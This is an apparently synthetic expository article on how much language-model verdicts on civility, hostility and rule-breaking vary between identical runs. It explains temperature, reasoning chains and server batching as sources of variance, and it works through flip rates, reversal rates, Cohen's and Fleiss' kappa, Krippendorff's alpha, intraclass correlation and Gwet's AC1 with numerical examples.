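# Run-to-run variance in language models that judge human conduct

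## Language models as judges of tone, civility and rule-breaking

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests with text. Companies, public bodies and researchers now use such models to judge what people write and do, for example how angry a customer's message is, whether a comment is civil, or whether a post breaks a rule. Human reviewers and programs that each handled one task used to do this work. A language model is faster than a reviewer and, unlike the older programs, takes instructions in ordinary language.

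A model can return different answers about the same text when someone sends the same request twice. The answer can also change when someone rewords the instructions or switches models. Here, an item is the thing being judged, such as one comment or one account of someone's behaviour, and a verdict is the model's output on that item. Runs are independent calls to a model with the same item, instructions and settings.

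### Three kinds of task

In an invented example, a phone company wants its angriest customers to reach a senior agent first. A customer writes, "This is the third time I've asked. Cancel it today." In its prompt, the written instructions sent to the model, the company asks for a hostility score from 1 (friendly) to 5 (abusive), and the model returns a 3. The customer has broken no rule, and the score only determines their place in the queue.

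A newspaper has a language model rate the civility of readers' comments from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most civil, and hides any comment rated below 3. A reader posts, "Anyone who believes these figures can't count," under an article on cycle lanes. The comment could be mocking the statistics or insulting other readers, but the model has to give it a single rating.

A gardening forum has a written rule against selling. A member offers spare tomato seedlings and adds that "a small contribution towards compost" would be welcome. The model must return either "violation" or "no violation", and the answer depends on whether the contribution makes the offer a sale.

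A one-point change in a rating does little harm in the phone company's queue, but at the newspaper a drop from 3 to 2 gets a comment removed, because the newspaper uses a cut-off to decide which comments stay up.

### What the judge receives and returns

A request normally contains the item to be judged, the text of the rule and the required form of the answer. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a short request to test seven models on posts from Bluesky, a microblogging platform. They told the model that it was a social media moderator and gave it Bluesky's definition of rude: "Rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose." They then asked for a lowercase yes or no and supplied the post. The instructions are fewer than forty words long and do not define "constructive purpose",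 so the model has to interpret it.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's full policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They sorted this text into definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules on scope and exceptions. Models given only the label definitions tend to flag too much. When the detailed rules were added to the prompt, models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to the human annotators.

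The form of the verdict depends on the system. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited several models built for moderation, alongside general-purpose models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe flag and a category of harm. Google's ShieldGemma returns a probability that the text violates a policy, based on the weight the model puts on "Yes" against "No" as its next word. Users must then choose a cut-off, and Chance and Chang chose 0.5. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can return a label and a written reason.

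The reasons a model gives for a verdict are useful to a moderator who has to answer a complaint, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached that verdict. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to the prompt, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions did.

### Where operators use them

Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years the standard tool for rating comments. It is a fixed classifier that, as Chou and colleagues describe it, takes in text and returns scores between 0 and 1 for attributes such as toxicity and threat. A website can choose its own cut-off score but cannot change how the classifier defines toxicity. Jigsaw will shut the service down on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort and offers no direct help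 with migration.

Chance and Chang report that platforms are turning instead to models that receive the policy in the prompt. A platform can then change its rule by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model. Unlike with Perspective, the wording of that paragraph can also affect the verdict.

Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to assess whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's written rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). It will take over enforcement from Automod, an older tool that looks for particular words and patterns. By August 2026 Reddit had tested Rules Hub in over 700 communities and was opening it to every new one. Moderators choose which rules to automate and whether the system sends posts that break them to a queue, filters them or removes them, according to a Reddit description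 quoted by Social Media Today. Moderators can let the system remove posts with no human involved, though Android Authority reports that Reddit does not yet consider it ready for larger communities.

Reddit itself also enforces rules across the whole site. In July 2026 it extended automated enforcement against hate and violence to all English text, acting less than five seconds after detection, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). It uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account.

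Meta is making a larger change, but less detail about it is public. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Meta does not name the technology, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes tools built on large language models. On its policy page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will compare any system with its most experienced reviewers before deploying it, and that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Meta reports that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It has published no comparable figures for incivility.

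Much of the research uses posts from Bluesky, which is cautious about automating judgments of conduct. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky uses software to assign labels for pornography, graphic images and self-harm, but human moderators still assign the labels "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

Fewer uses on staff are documented, and some barely involve judgment. Burger King is testing headsets that run on OpenAI's technology in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). The system can track how often employees say words like "welcome" and "please" and report this to managers. The company describes it as a coaching tool and says it does not score individuals.

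In NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), the police chief of Alameda, California, shows a reporter an automated assessment of a traffic stop. The assessment credited the officer with a "high degree of professionalism", in part because he had quickly explained the stop. The product, Truleo, analyses transcripts of body-camera video. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls for independent testing of the benefits claimed for such systems.

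A Stanford team has done some of that testing on a different set of models, which it trained on New York police transcripts. The team used word-frequency statistics and fine-tuned language models (existing models with extra training on one task) to find encounters that officers should have documented as stops but had not. On the project's page, *AI for Research*, the team reports that 36.3% of the 300 recordings ranked most suspicious were undocumented stops, against 18.7% under the random sampling that the department's monitor uses. The models only choose which recordings experts should watch first, so an unstable score wastes some of an expert's time but does not by itself put a finding on anyone's record.

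### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Meta's policy page lists consistency and accuracy as separate aims for its systems. Reliability is how consistently a verdict repeats when nothing relevant has changed. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, includes under reliability both getting the same result on repeated administrations and getting the same result across prompts with equivalent meaning. Accuracy is how often verdicts match the right answer, where one exists. Validity is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure.

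A model can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. Suppose the gardening forum's model returns "violation" for the seedlings post on all ten runs. Its verdicts are perfectly reliable, but they are all wrong if the forum's owner wrote the rule to stop commercial sellers and is happy for neighbours to chip in for compost. Poor reliability, however, limits accuracy. If the model returns "violation" five times and "no violation" five times, half of its verdicts must be wrong, whichever answer is right.

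A measurement can be consistent and accurate but still not valid. A headset can count consistently and correctly how often someone says "please", but the count may not measure friendliness, since a sullen employee can recite the word and a warm one can skip it. Burger King itself calls the key words "one of many signals". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to Perspective's scores, pointing out that researchers who relied on them adopted one company's definition of a contested concept.

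In practice, researchers measure accuracy as agreement with human annotators. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random Bluesky posts, and their annotators judged 2.7% of them unsafe, a label that covers pornography as well as rudeness and threats. With the full policy in its prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts (about 18 of 27) and wrongly flagged about 15 others, so 55% of its flags matched the annotators' judgments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether a second run would wrongly flag the same posts. Lin asks for evidence of reliability as well as agreement with human coders when a tool will classify text repeatedly, which seems a fair minimum.

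Errors come in two sorts. Suppose everyone at the phone company agrees that the customer's message deserves a 3 for hostility. One model gives it 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3 on five runs. The scores scatter around the right value with no consistent direction, and this is random error. Another model gives it 4 every time, which is bias: an error that pushes the same way on each run. A simple way to write this is

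score = true value + bias + random error

where only the last term changes from run to run. The first model averages 3. The second averages 4 however often the company repeats the request, and anyone who checked only for repeatability would prefer it.

Bias can affect some groups more than others. Chance and Chang tested their systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed, so the same word can express solidarity or contempt. No system agreed reliably with annotators from those communities, and every system did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A model whose judgments vary little between runs could still repeatedly misjudge the same speakers.

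### What can vary while the conduct stays the same

A language model can give different verdicts on the same comment. Even an identical request can produce a different verdict, because of how models choose words and how servers process requests. Changes to the prompt can also affect the verdict. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)", although the label was morally irrelevant.

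The choice of model also affects the verdict. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same full policy to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two models that anyone can download and run. The two usually agreed, but Qwen often judged some posts safe that Gemma had labelled rude. When the researchers asked for supporting passages in these cases, Gemma more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it.

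Finally, a provider can update a model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues report that the model behind Perspective changed without version numbers or disclosure, and Lin lists silent updates among the common reasons researchers cannot reproduce a result. A change in the model can then look like a change in the behaviour it judges. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a similar effect with human reviewers. The measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta says its next reports will use AI in measuring prevalence.

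### Why conduct is a hard case

Many judgments about conduct can't be checked against a source the way a date read off an invoice can. Chou and colleagues found that pairs of human moderators agreed on whether Bluesky posts were rude in 83–92% of cases, and that the models matched Bluesky's own moderators in 84–91%. A model can therefore be wrong by one careful reader's standard and right by another's. The reclaimed-slur collection that Chance and Chang used has no official answers. It records labels from at least five community members for each post, and Chance and Chang had to set their own threshold to get a single label.

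The text also often lacks the evidence needed to settle a case. Whether a slur or an insult is friendly, for example, depends on who says it and to whom. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warn that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language" (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

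A wrong finding of abuse can lead to a user losing an account or an employee getting a mark on their record, which is more serious than a wrong date on an invoice that someone has to correct. If a platform acts on a single run, the person judged sees only one verdict and cannot tell whether another run would have cleared them.

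## Why the same request can return a different verdict

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. After reading the gardening forum's rule and the post about seedlings, a model might give "violation" a probability of 0.6 and "no violation" 0.4 (treating each answer as a single token, for simplicity). One run can then return "violation" and the next "no violation", even though the probabilities were the same.

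### Temperature

Most software picks the token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, describes the calculation. The model produces a raw score z for each possible token. The software divides every score by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

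probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When there are only two possible answers, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the odds are 9 to 1 for "violation", a probability of 0.9. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1 and the probability 0.99. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the probability to 0.75. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, a method called greedy decoding.

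Lowering the temperature reduces variation less in close cases. If "violation" has a probability of 0.55 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises it only to 0.60, and even 0.1 raises it only to 0.88. At 0 the model would return "violation" on every run, but the case for that verdict would be no stronger than before. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) turned off random sampling for three models that were checking news summaries for factual errors. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for single runs with sampling on. They treat this as a drawback of turning sampling off, though the differences are no larger than the usual spread between runs.

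*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used one language model to score 30 chatbot answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Ranking the answers by their mean scores worked about equally well at all three temperatures. This was a fairly easy test, because the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, and a mean of five scores is steadier than the single score a platform would normally act on.

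People who use a model as a judge do not always know its temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grading model without setting a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0.

Some recent models do not let the user set the temperature. Tamba reports that Anthropic dropped the setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna enforces a temperature of 1.0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a minimum of 1.0 for the GPT-5 models it used to grade programming homework. In that study, each of four models graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of 0, gave 15 students the same score every time. GPT-5 did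 so for 3 students, and its scores for one piece of work could differ by as much as 5 points. *Beyond Unit Tests* links this difference to temperature, which is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. They compute each token from the tokens before it, so a difference in the first sentence can affect everything that follows, including the verdict.

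In the seedlings case, suppose that 40% of runs open with "The member asks for money" and 60% with "The member is sharing spare plants". After the opening about money, the model returns "violation" 95% of the time, and after the opening about sharing, 10% of the time. Overall, the probability of "violation" is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44

A moderator who read either run would probably see a coherent argument and a firm conclusion, with no sign that the two verdicts were almost equally likely. The probability that the model assigns to "violation" at the end does not show this either, because by then the reasoning has mostly determined the verdict. The only direct way to estimate the 0.44 is to send the request many times.

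Reasoning does not necessarily make verdicts less stable. If a post offers ten trays of seedlings at a stated price, the model should reach "violation" whether its reasoning starts with the plants or the price.

### Rounding and shared servers

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but verdicts can still change. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually work with fewer digits and perform a vast number of additions for each token.

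On a commercial service, the order of addition can depend on how many requests other customers are sending. The server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, which is faster. Zhu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* that the routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, can give slightly different results for batches of different sizes. The raw scores for the same comment can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet times. Usually the highest-scoring token stays the same. But when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one scores higher, and if that happens early in the reasoning, the rest of the text can change too.

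Zhu and Zhang measured how large these shifts are. They had a model at temperature 0 estimate the probability that a worked solution to an arithmetic problem was correct, and repeated some of the requests. The median change was 0.007. One estimate in twenty moved by more than 0.08, and the largest change was 0.17. With a cut-off at 0.5, noise of this size would change only a few verdicts, those with probabilities close to the cut-off.

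Operators can run a model on their own hardware, with kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size. When Zhu and Zhang tried this with one open model, it reduced disagreement between runs while the server was quiet. Under many simultaneous requests, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of the commercial services. They conclude that heavy load can cause this much instability, but do not claim that it explains the instability of commercial services, whose servers they could not inspect.

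### How often two runs disagree

All these causes can go into one number, p, the probability that a run flags a given item. Two independent runs disagree when the first flags the item and the second does not, which has probability p(1−p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

2p(1−p)

A borderline item is one that a model flags on some runs and not on others. If the model flags an item with probability p on each run, two independent runs give different verdicts with probability 2p(1−p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and 2% when p is 0.99. The flip rate of a collection is the share of its items whose verdict differs between two runs, and its expected value is the average of 2p(1−p) over all the items.

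Suppose a platform uses a model to check 1,000 posts. The model flags each of 50 posts in half of its runs, and each of the other 950 in one run out of a thousand.

| Posts | p | Expected flags in one run | Expected differences between two runs | Variance of the number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 950 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| All 1,000 | | about 26 | about 27 | about 13.4 |

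About 27 verdicts differ between two runs, a flip rate of 2.7%, and 25 of the 27 come from the borderline posts. The number of flagged posts varies less. Its standard deviation is the square root of 13.4, or about 4, so most runs flag between 22 and 30 posts. The total stays fairly steady because around 13 posts lose their flag on the second run and around 13 others gain one.

About half of the 26 or so posts flagged on one run would go unflagged on another, though a moderation team that watched only the daily count would see little wrong. This share, the reversal rate, is nearly twenty times the flip rate here, because the flip rate is calculated over all posts, including the hundreds that were never in doubt.

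The table also shows that the expected number of differing verdicts is twice the variance of the total. This holds for any values of p, because each item contributes 2p(1−p) to the first and p(1−p) to the second. It assumes that verdicts are independent across items and runs. A change that pushed many verdicts the same way at once, such as an unannounced model update, would break this assumption.

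### Experiments that repeat the request

Most of the recent experiments had language models grade other models' answers. Judging conduct is a different task, so the rates below should not be applied to it directly, but the same mechanisms make verdicts vary in both.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks, each with two good answers, and asked each model 50 times per task which answer was better. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict on the task. On these figures, two runs on the same task would disagree about 14% to 23% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from a minority of tasks. GPT-4o-mini returned the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 tasks, while on 8 others more than a fifth of its runs went against the majority.

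Yagubyan then ran each comparison ten times at temperature 0. The share of runs that disagreed with the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the provider's servers, but some of it may come from the order of the two answers, which changed at random between runs. GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever answer came first. If a verdict depended entirely on order, even a perfectly repeatable model would choose each answer about half the time in this experiment. The models also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, so order could not affect the result. At temperature 1, their scores for the same answer still had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

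Tamba tested a Japanese safety grader that returns pass or fail rather than comparing pairs of answers. A developer may use the result to decide whether to release a model. At the default temperature, the grader's verdicts on borderline items changed across 20 identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% on some items. Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several settings. Even with greedy decoding, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items varied between runs.

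Numerical scores vary between runs, as yes-or-no verdicts do. Lau had five models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, ten times each, at temperatures 0 and 1. The models scored relevance most consistently and completeness least. Setting the temperature to 0 removed almost all the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced it for the two GPT-4o models, and made little difference for the two Claude models. At temperature 1, Gemini repeated its accuracy score on most questions but jumped between 0 and 1 on a few. Lau also found that models sometimes returned a score in the wrong format, which caused the software reading it to record a wrong or invalid number.

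Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on several tasks. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when runs agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3 when the models judged whether a news summary matched its article. It was lower for all three when they judged which of two chatbot conversations was better. Qwen 3, the most reliable of the three, gave the same answer on all three runs for only 61.3% of these comparisons, so any two of its runs disagreed on at least 26% of them on average.

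Zhu and Zhang ran the strictest test of the commercial services. They asked a model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem in 100 separate requests, then sent byte-identical requests a day later. Their preregistered pass mark, set before they collected the data, was 99 identical rankings, but they got 78. In a two-day follow-up, typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the delay did not explain the mismatches. Across four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

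A full ranking is unusually likely to change between runs. Ten solutions make 45 pairs, and swapping any two solutions produces a different ranking. In the same follow-up, the first-place solution was the same about 95% of the time, and the order of any given pair was the same about 98.6% of the time. Many of the solutions were also nearly tied in quality. The experiment shows that identical requests can produce different answers, but a platform that asks for yes or no should expect fewer changes than one that asks for a ranking of ten.

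### Reruns on toxic comments

Earlier studies tested whether models repeat their labels on comments that people wrote. In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 label the same 3,481 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube several times as hateful, offensive or toxic. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation*, González-Bustamante (2024) had models label 1,000 Twitter messages about protests in Argentina and Chile as toxic or not. The best performers then labelled them again at the same temperature and at higher ones. OpenAI's models were fairly reliable but never fully reproducible, while open models run on the researcher's own computer reproduced every label at the lowest temperature.

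The sample contained equal numbers of messages from each of five bands of Perspective's toxicity score. This gave it a much larger share of borderline messages than a platform would normally see, making it a demanding test of repeatability. None of these models is current, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In later tests on moral dilemmas, which resemble rule enforcement more than grading summaries does, models gave different answers across runs in 4 to 13% of cases.

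### Why repeated moderation runs can look stable

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, reached a much more reassuring result. They tested how well moderation systems, including specialised filters and general-purpose language models, identified harmful content. They ran the systems five times on 1,400 requests to chatbots and 1,300 pairs of a request and a reply, with temperature set to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Across the 45 combinations of system and dataset with five full repetitions, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points, which they call negligible.

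That is a fair description for their purpose of comparing the accuracy of systems, but it does not show that individual verdicts were stable. Accuracy is a total, like the number of flagged posts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A standard deviation of 0.0074 on 1,400 requests is about 10 requests, which gives a variance of about 107. By the relation above, a system with that much variation would change roughly 215 verdicts, or 15%, between two runs.

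Most of the systems varied far less than this. On the 1,100 harmful requests, several filters that the researchers ran on their own hardware, including Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, had detection rates that matched to within 0.05 points from run to run, so they can have changed almost no verdicts. GPT-5.2, which ran at its provider's default settings, had an interval of plus or minus 0.6 points. The same calculation suggests that it changed roughly 50 to 60 of the 1,100 verdicts between runs, or about 5%. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these figures show that two systems with "negligible" variation in accuracy can differ greatly in how many verdicts they change.

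Haldar and Hockenmaier's results show the same pattern. Qwen 3's accuracy on the news summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs, but its alpha of 0.79 means that a fair number of individual labels changed.

The choice of items explains much of the remaining gap between the studies. Waibl and colleagues deliberately kept only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so p should have been close to 0 or 1 for most of them. Yagubyan instead chose pairs of answers of similar quality, and Tamba concentrated on items near the boundary. With the same settings, a model could return the same verdict almost every time on one collection and give inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the items in another.

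A platform cannot estimate its flip rate from a published study unless the study's items resemble its own posts. Most ordinary posts are harmless, and annotators judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts collected by Majumdar and colleagues to be unsafe. The flip rate across all posts is therefore almost guaranteed to be low, and it is a poor guide to how often verdicts flip on the posts that the platform removes.

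Suppose instead that, of the 1,000 posts in the earlier example, 25 are clear violations that the model flags 99% of the time, 5 are posts it flags half the time, and each of the remaining 970 is flagged once in a thousand runs. The model now flags about 28 posts per run, close to the earlier 26, so the daily count would look much the same in both cases. But only about 5 verdicts differ between two runs, and about 9% of flags are reversed on a second run, compared with half in the original example. The platform could tell which case it was in by sending the flagged posts through the model again, which would take fewer than 30 extra calls.

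## Statistics for agreement between verdicts

Suppose a platform runs its model twice over the same 1,000 posts. Each run flags 27 posts, and 20 posts are flagged both times. So 7 posts are flagged only on run 1, 7 only on run 2, and 966 on neither.

| | Run 2: flag | Run 2: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: flag | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Run 1: no flag | 7 | 966 | 973 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

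Common statistics for summarising a table like this range from 0.73 to 0.99 for these two runs, mainly because they give different weight to the 966 posts that neither run flagged.

### Percent agreement and the reversal rate

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict both times:

(20 + 966) / 1,000 = 98.6%

The flip rate is the remaining 1.4%. Percent agreement is easy to understand, and a platform can use it to estimate how many verdicts would change if it ran everything again. But when flags are rare, percent agreement is high almost regardless of which posts each run flags. If the two runs had each flagged 27 posts with none in common, they would still have agreed on 946 of the 1,000 posts, or 94.6%.

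The reversal rate starts from the flagged posts. Run 1 flagged 27, and 7 of them lost the flag on run 2:

7 / 27 = 25.9%

For people whose posts were among the 27 that the platform removed, the 98.6% agreement rate mostly describes other posts, which were never in doubt. The reversal rate shows that a second run would have cleared about a quarter of the removed posts. People whose posts stayed up have much less at stake, since run 2 flagged only 7 of the 973 posts that run 1 had passed (0.7%).

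The reversal rate can depend on which run is the starting point. If run 2 had flagged only 20 posts, all of them among run 1's 27, the rate would be 26% from run 1 to run 2 and zero from run 2 to run 1. Such gaps arise only by chance between reruns of one configuration, but they can be consistent between two different models. A comparison of models should therefore report the rate in both directions.

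A rate calculated from 27 posts is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval here runs from about 13% to 45%. With ten times as many posts and the same proportions, it would run from about 21% to 31%.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who decide by tossing coins will agree half the time. To allow for this, statisticians subtract the agreement they would expect by chance, then divide by the largest gain over chance that was possible:

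(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Several coefficients share this formula and differ only in how they calculate the expected agreement.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps each rater's own flagging rate but assumes that the raters distribute their flags independently. In the example, each run flags a post with probability 0.027:

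both flag: 0.027 × 0.027 = 0.0007

neither flags: 0.973 × 0.973 = 0.9467

expected agreement: 0.0007 + 0.9467 = 0.9475 (before rounding)

kappa = (0.986 − 0.9475) / (1 − 0.9475) = 0.0385 / 0.0525 = 0.73

Chance alone would produce agreement on 94.7% of posts, and the two runs cover 73% of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

Kappa is closely related to the reversal rate. When both runs flag the same number of posts, a little algebra gives

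kappa = 1 − reversal rate / share of posts not flagged

which here is 1 − 0.259/0.973 = 0.73. If flags are rare, the share of posts not flagged is close to 1, so kappa is roughly 1 minus the reversal rate.

Cohen's kappa suits two distinct raters that sort items into unordered categories, such as a model and a moderator that each label comments as violations or non-violations.

### More than two runs, and missing verdicts

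Fleiss' kappa works for any number of runs. For each post, the analyst calculates the share of pairs of runs that agree. If f of R runs flag the post, that share is

[f(f − 1) + (R − f)(R − f − 1)] / [R(R − 1)]

When three of five runs flag a post, the share of pairs of runs that agree is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. The average of this share over all posts is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is π² + (1 − π)², where π is the flagging rate pooled across runs. Pooling makes sense for reruns because "run 1" and "run 2" are only labels, with no flagging rates of their own. In the example both runs flag at the same rate, so Fleiss' kappa is also 0.73.

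Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two raters and yes-or-no verdicts. It uses the total number of verdicts n, the numbers of each kind n₀ and n₁, and the number of items d on which the raters disagree:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

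The two runs produce 2,000 verdicts, of which 54 are flags and 1,946 are not, and they disagree on 14 posts. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1,999 × 14)/(1,946 × 54) = 0.73. It differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample adjustment, which here changes the fourth decimal place.

Alpha's practical advantage is that it allows for missing verdicts, since models sometimes refuse to answer. When Majumdar and colleagues put examples of earlier moderation decisions in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 gave no verdict on 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Alpha uses every post with at least two verdicts and drops the others. If a model tends to refuse the hardest posts, alpha will make it seem more consistent than it is, so refusals need to be counted separately.

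### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa gives a change from 1 to 2 the same weight as a change from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa gives larger changes a larger penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance

The penalty is either the distance between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

Suppose the phone company scores 100 messages for hostility twice on a five-point scale. Each run gives each score to 20 messages. Sixty messages get the same score both times, and the other 40 move by one point.

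| Version of kappa | Observed | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted (agreement) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Linear (penalty) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic (penalty) | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

Weighted kappa gives a drop from 6 to 5 the same penalty as a drop from 3 to 2, so it suits the phone company's queue better than the newspaper's cut-off. The newspaper should convert each score to "hide" or "keep" and calculate agreement on those labels.

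Alpha can also take account of how far apart the values are. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with some missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced scores. It rises because most of the mismatched values are only one point apart.

For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items, and it has two main forms:

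consistency = V(items) / [V(items) + V(residual)]

absolute agreement = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(residual) is whatever is left.

Suppose the newspaper tries two models on five comments. Model A rates their civility 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Model B rates each comment one point higher. The order of the comments and the gaps between them are the same for both models, so the consistency form is 1. The variance is 2.5 for items, 0.5 for raters and zero for the residual, so the absolute-agreement form is 2.5/3.0 = 0.83. The newspaper hides comments rated below 3, so it would hide the first comment if it used Model A but not if it used Model B. Absolute agreement is therefore the right form wherever a cut-off applies, while consistency is enough for sorting a queue.

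No rerun of the same configuration is consistently stricter than another, so the two forms give nearly the same value. With a flag scored as 1 and no flag as 0, both are 0.73 for the 1,000 posts. Quadratic-weighted kappa estimates the same quantity, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems.

### Gwet's AC1

In AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, the statistician Kilem Gwet argues that the expected chance agreement in Cohen's kappa has no clear meaning unless raters judge independently of each other, which good raters do not. His alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's general formula but defines expected agreement differently.

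Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the reasoning. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a coin on the others. When at least one rater tosses a coin, the two agree half the time, so the chance agreement is half the share of items on which someone guesses. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when raters flag half the items and falls towards 0 as flags become rare. Halving it gives the expected agreement:

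2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.027 × 0.973 = 0.0525

AC1 = (0.986 − 0.0525) / (1 − 0.0525) = 0.9335 / 0.9475 = 0.99

Kappa puts the expected agreement at 94.7% and AC1 puts it at 5.3%, which is the whole difference between 0.73 and 0.99.

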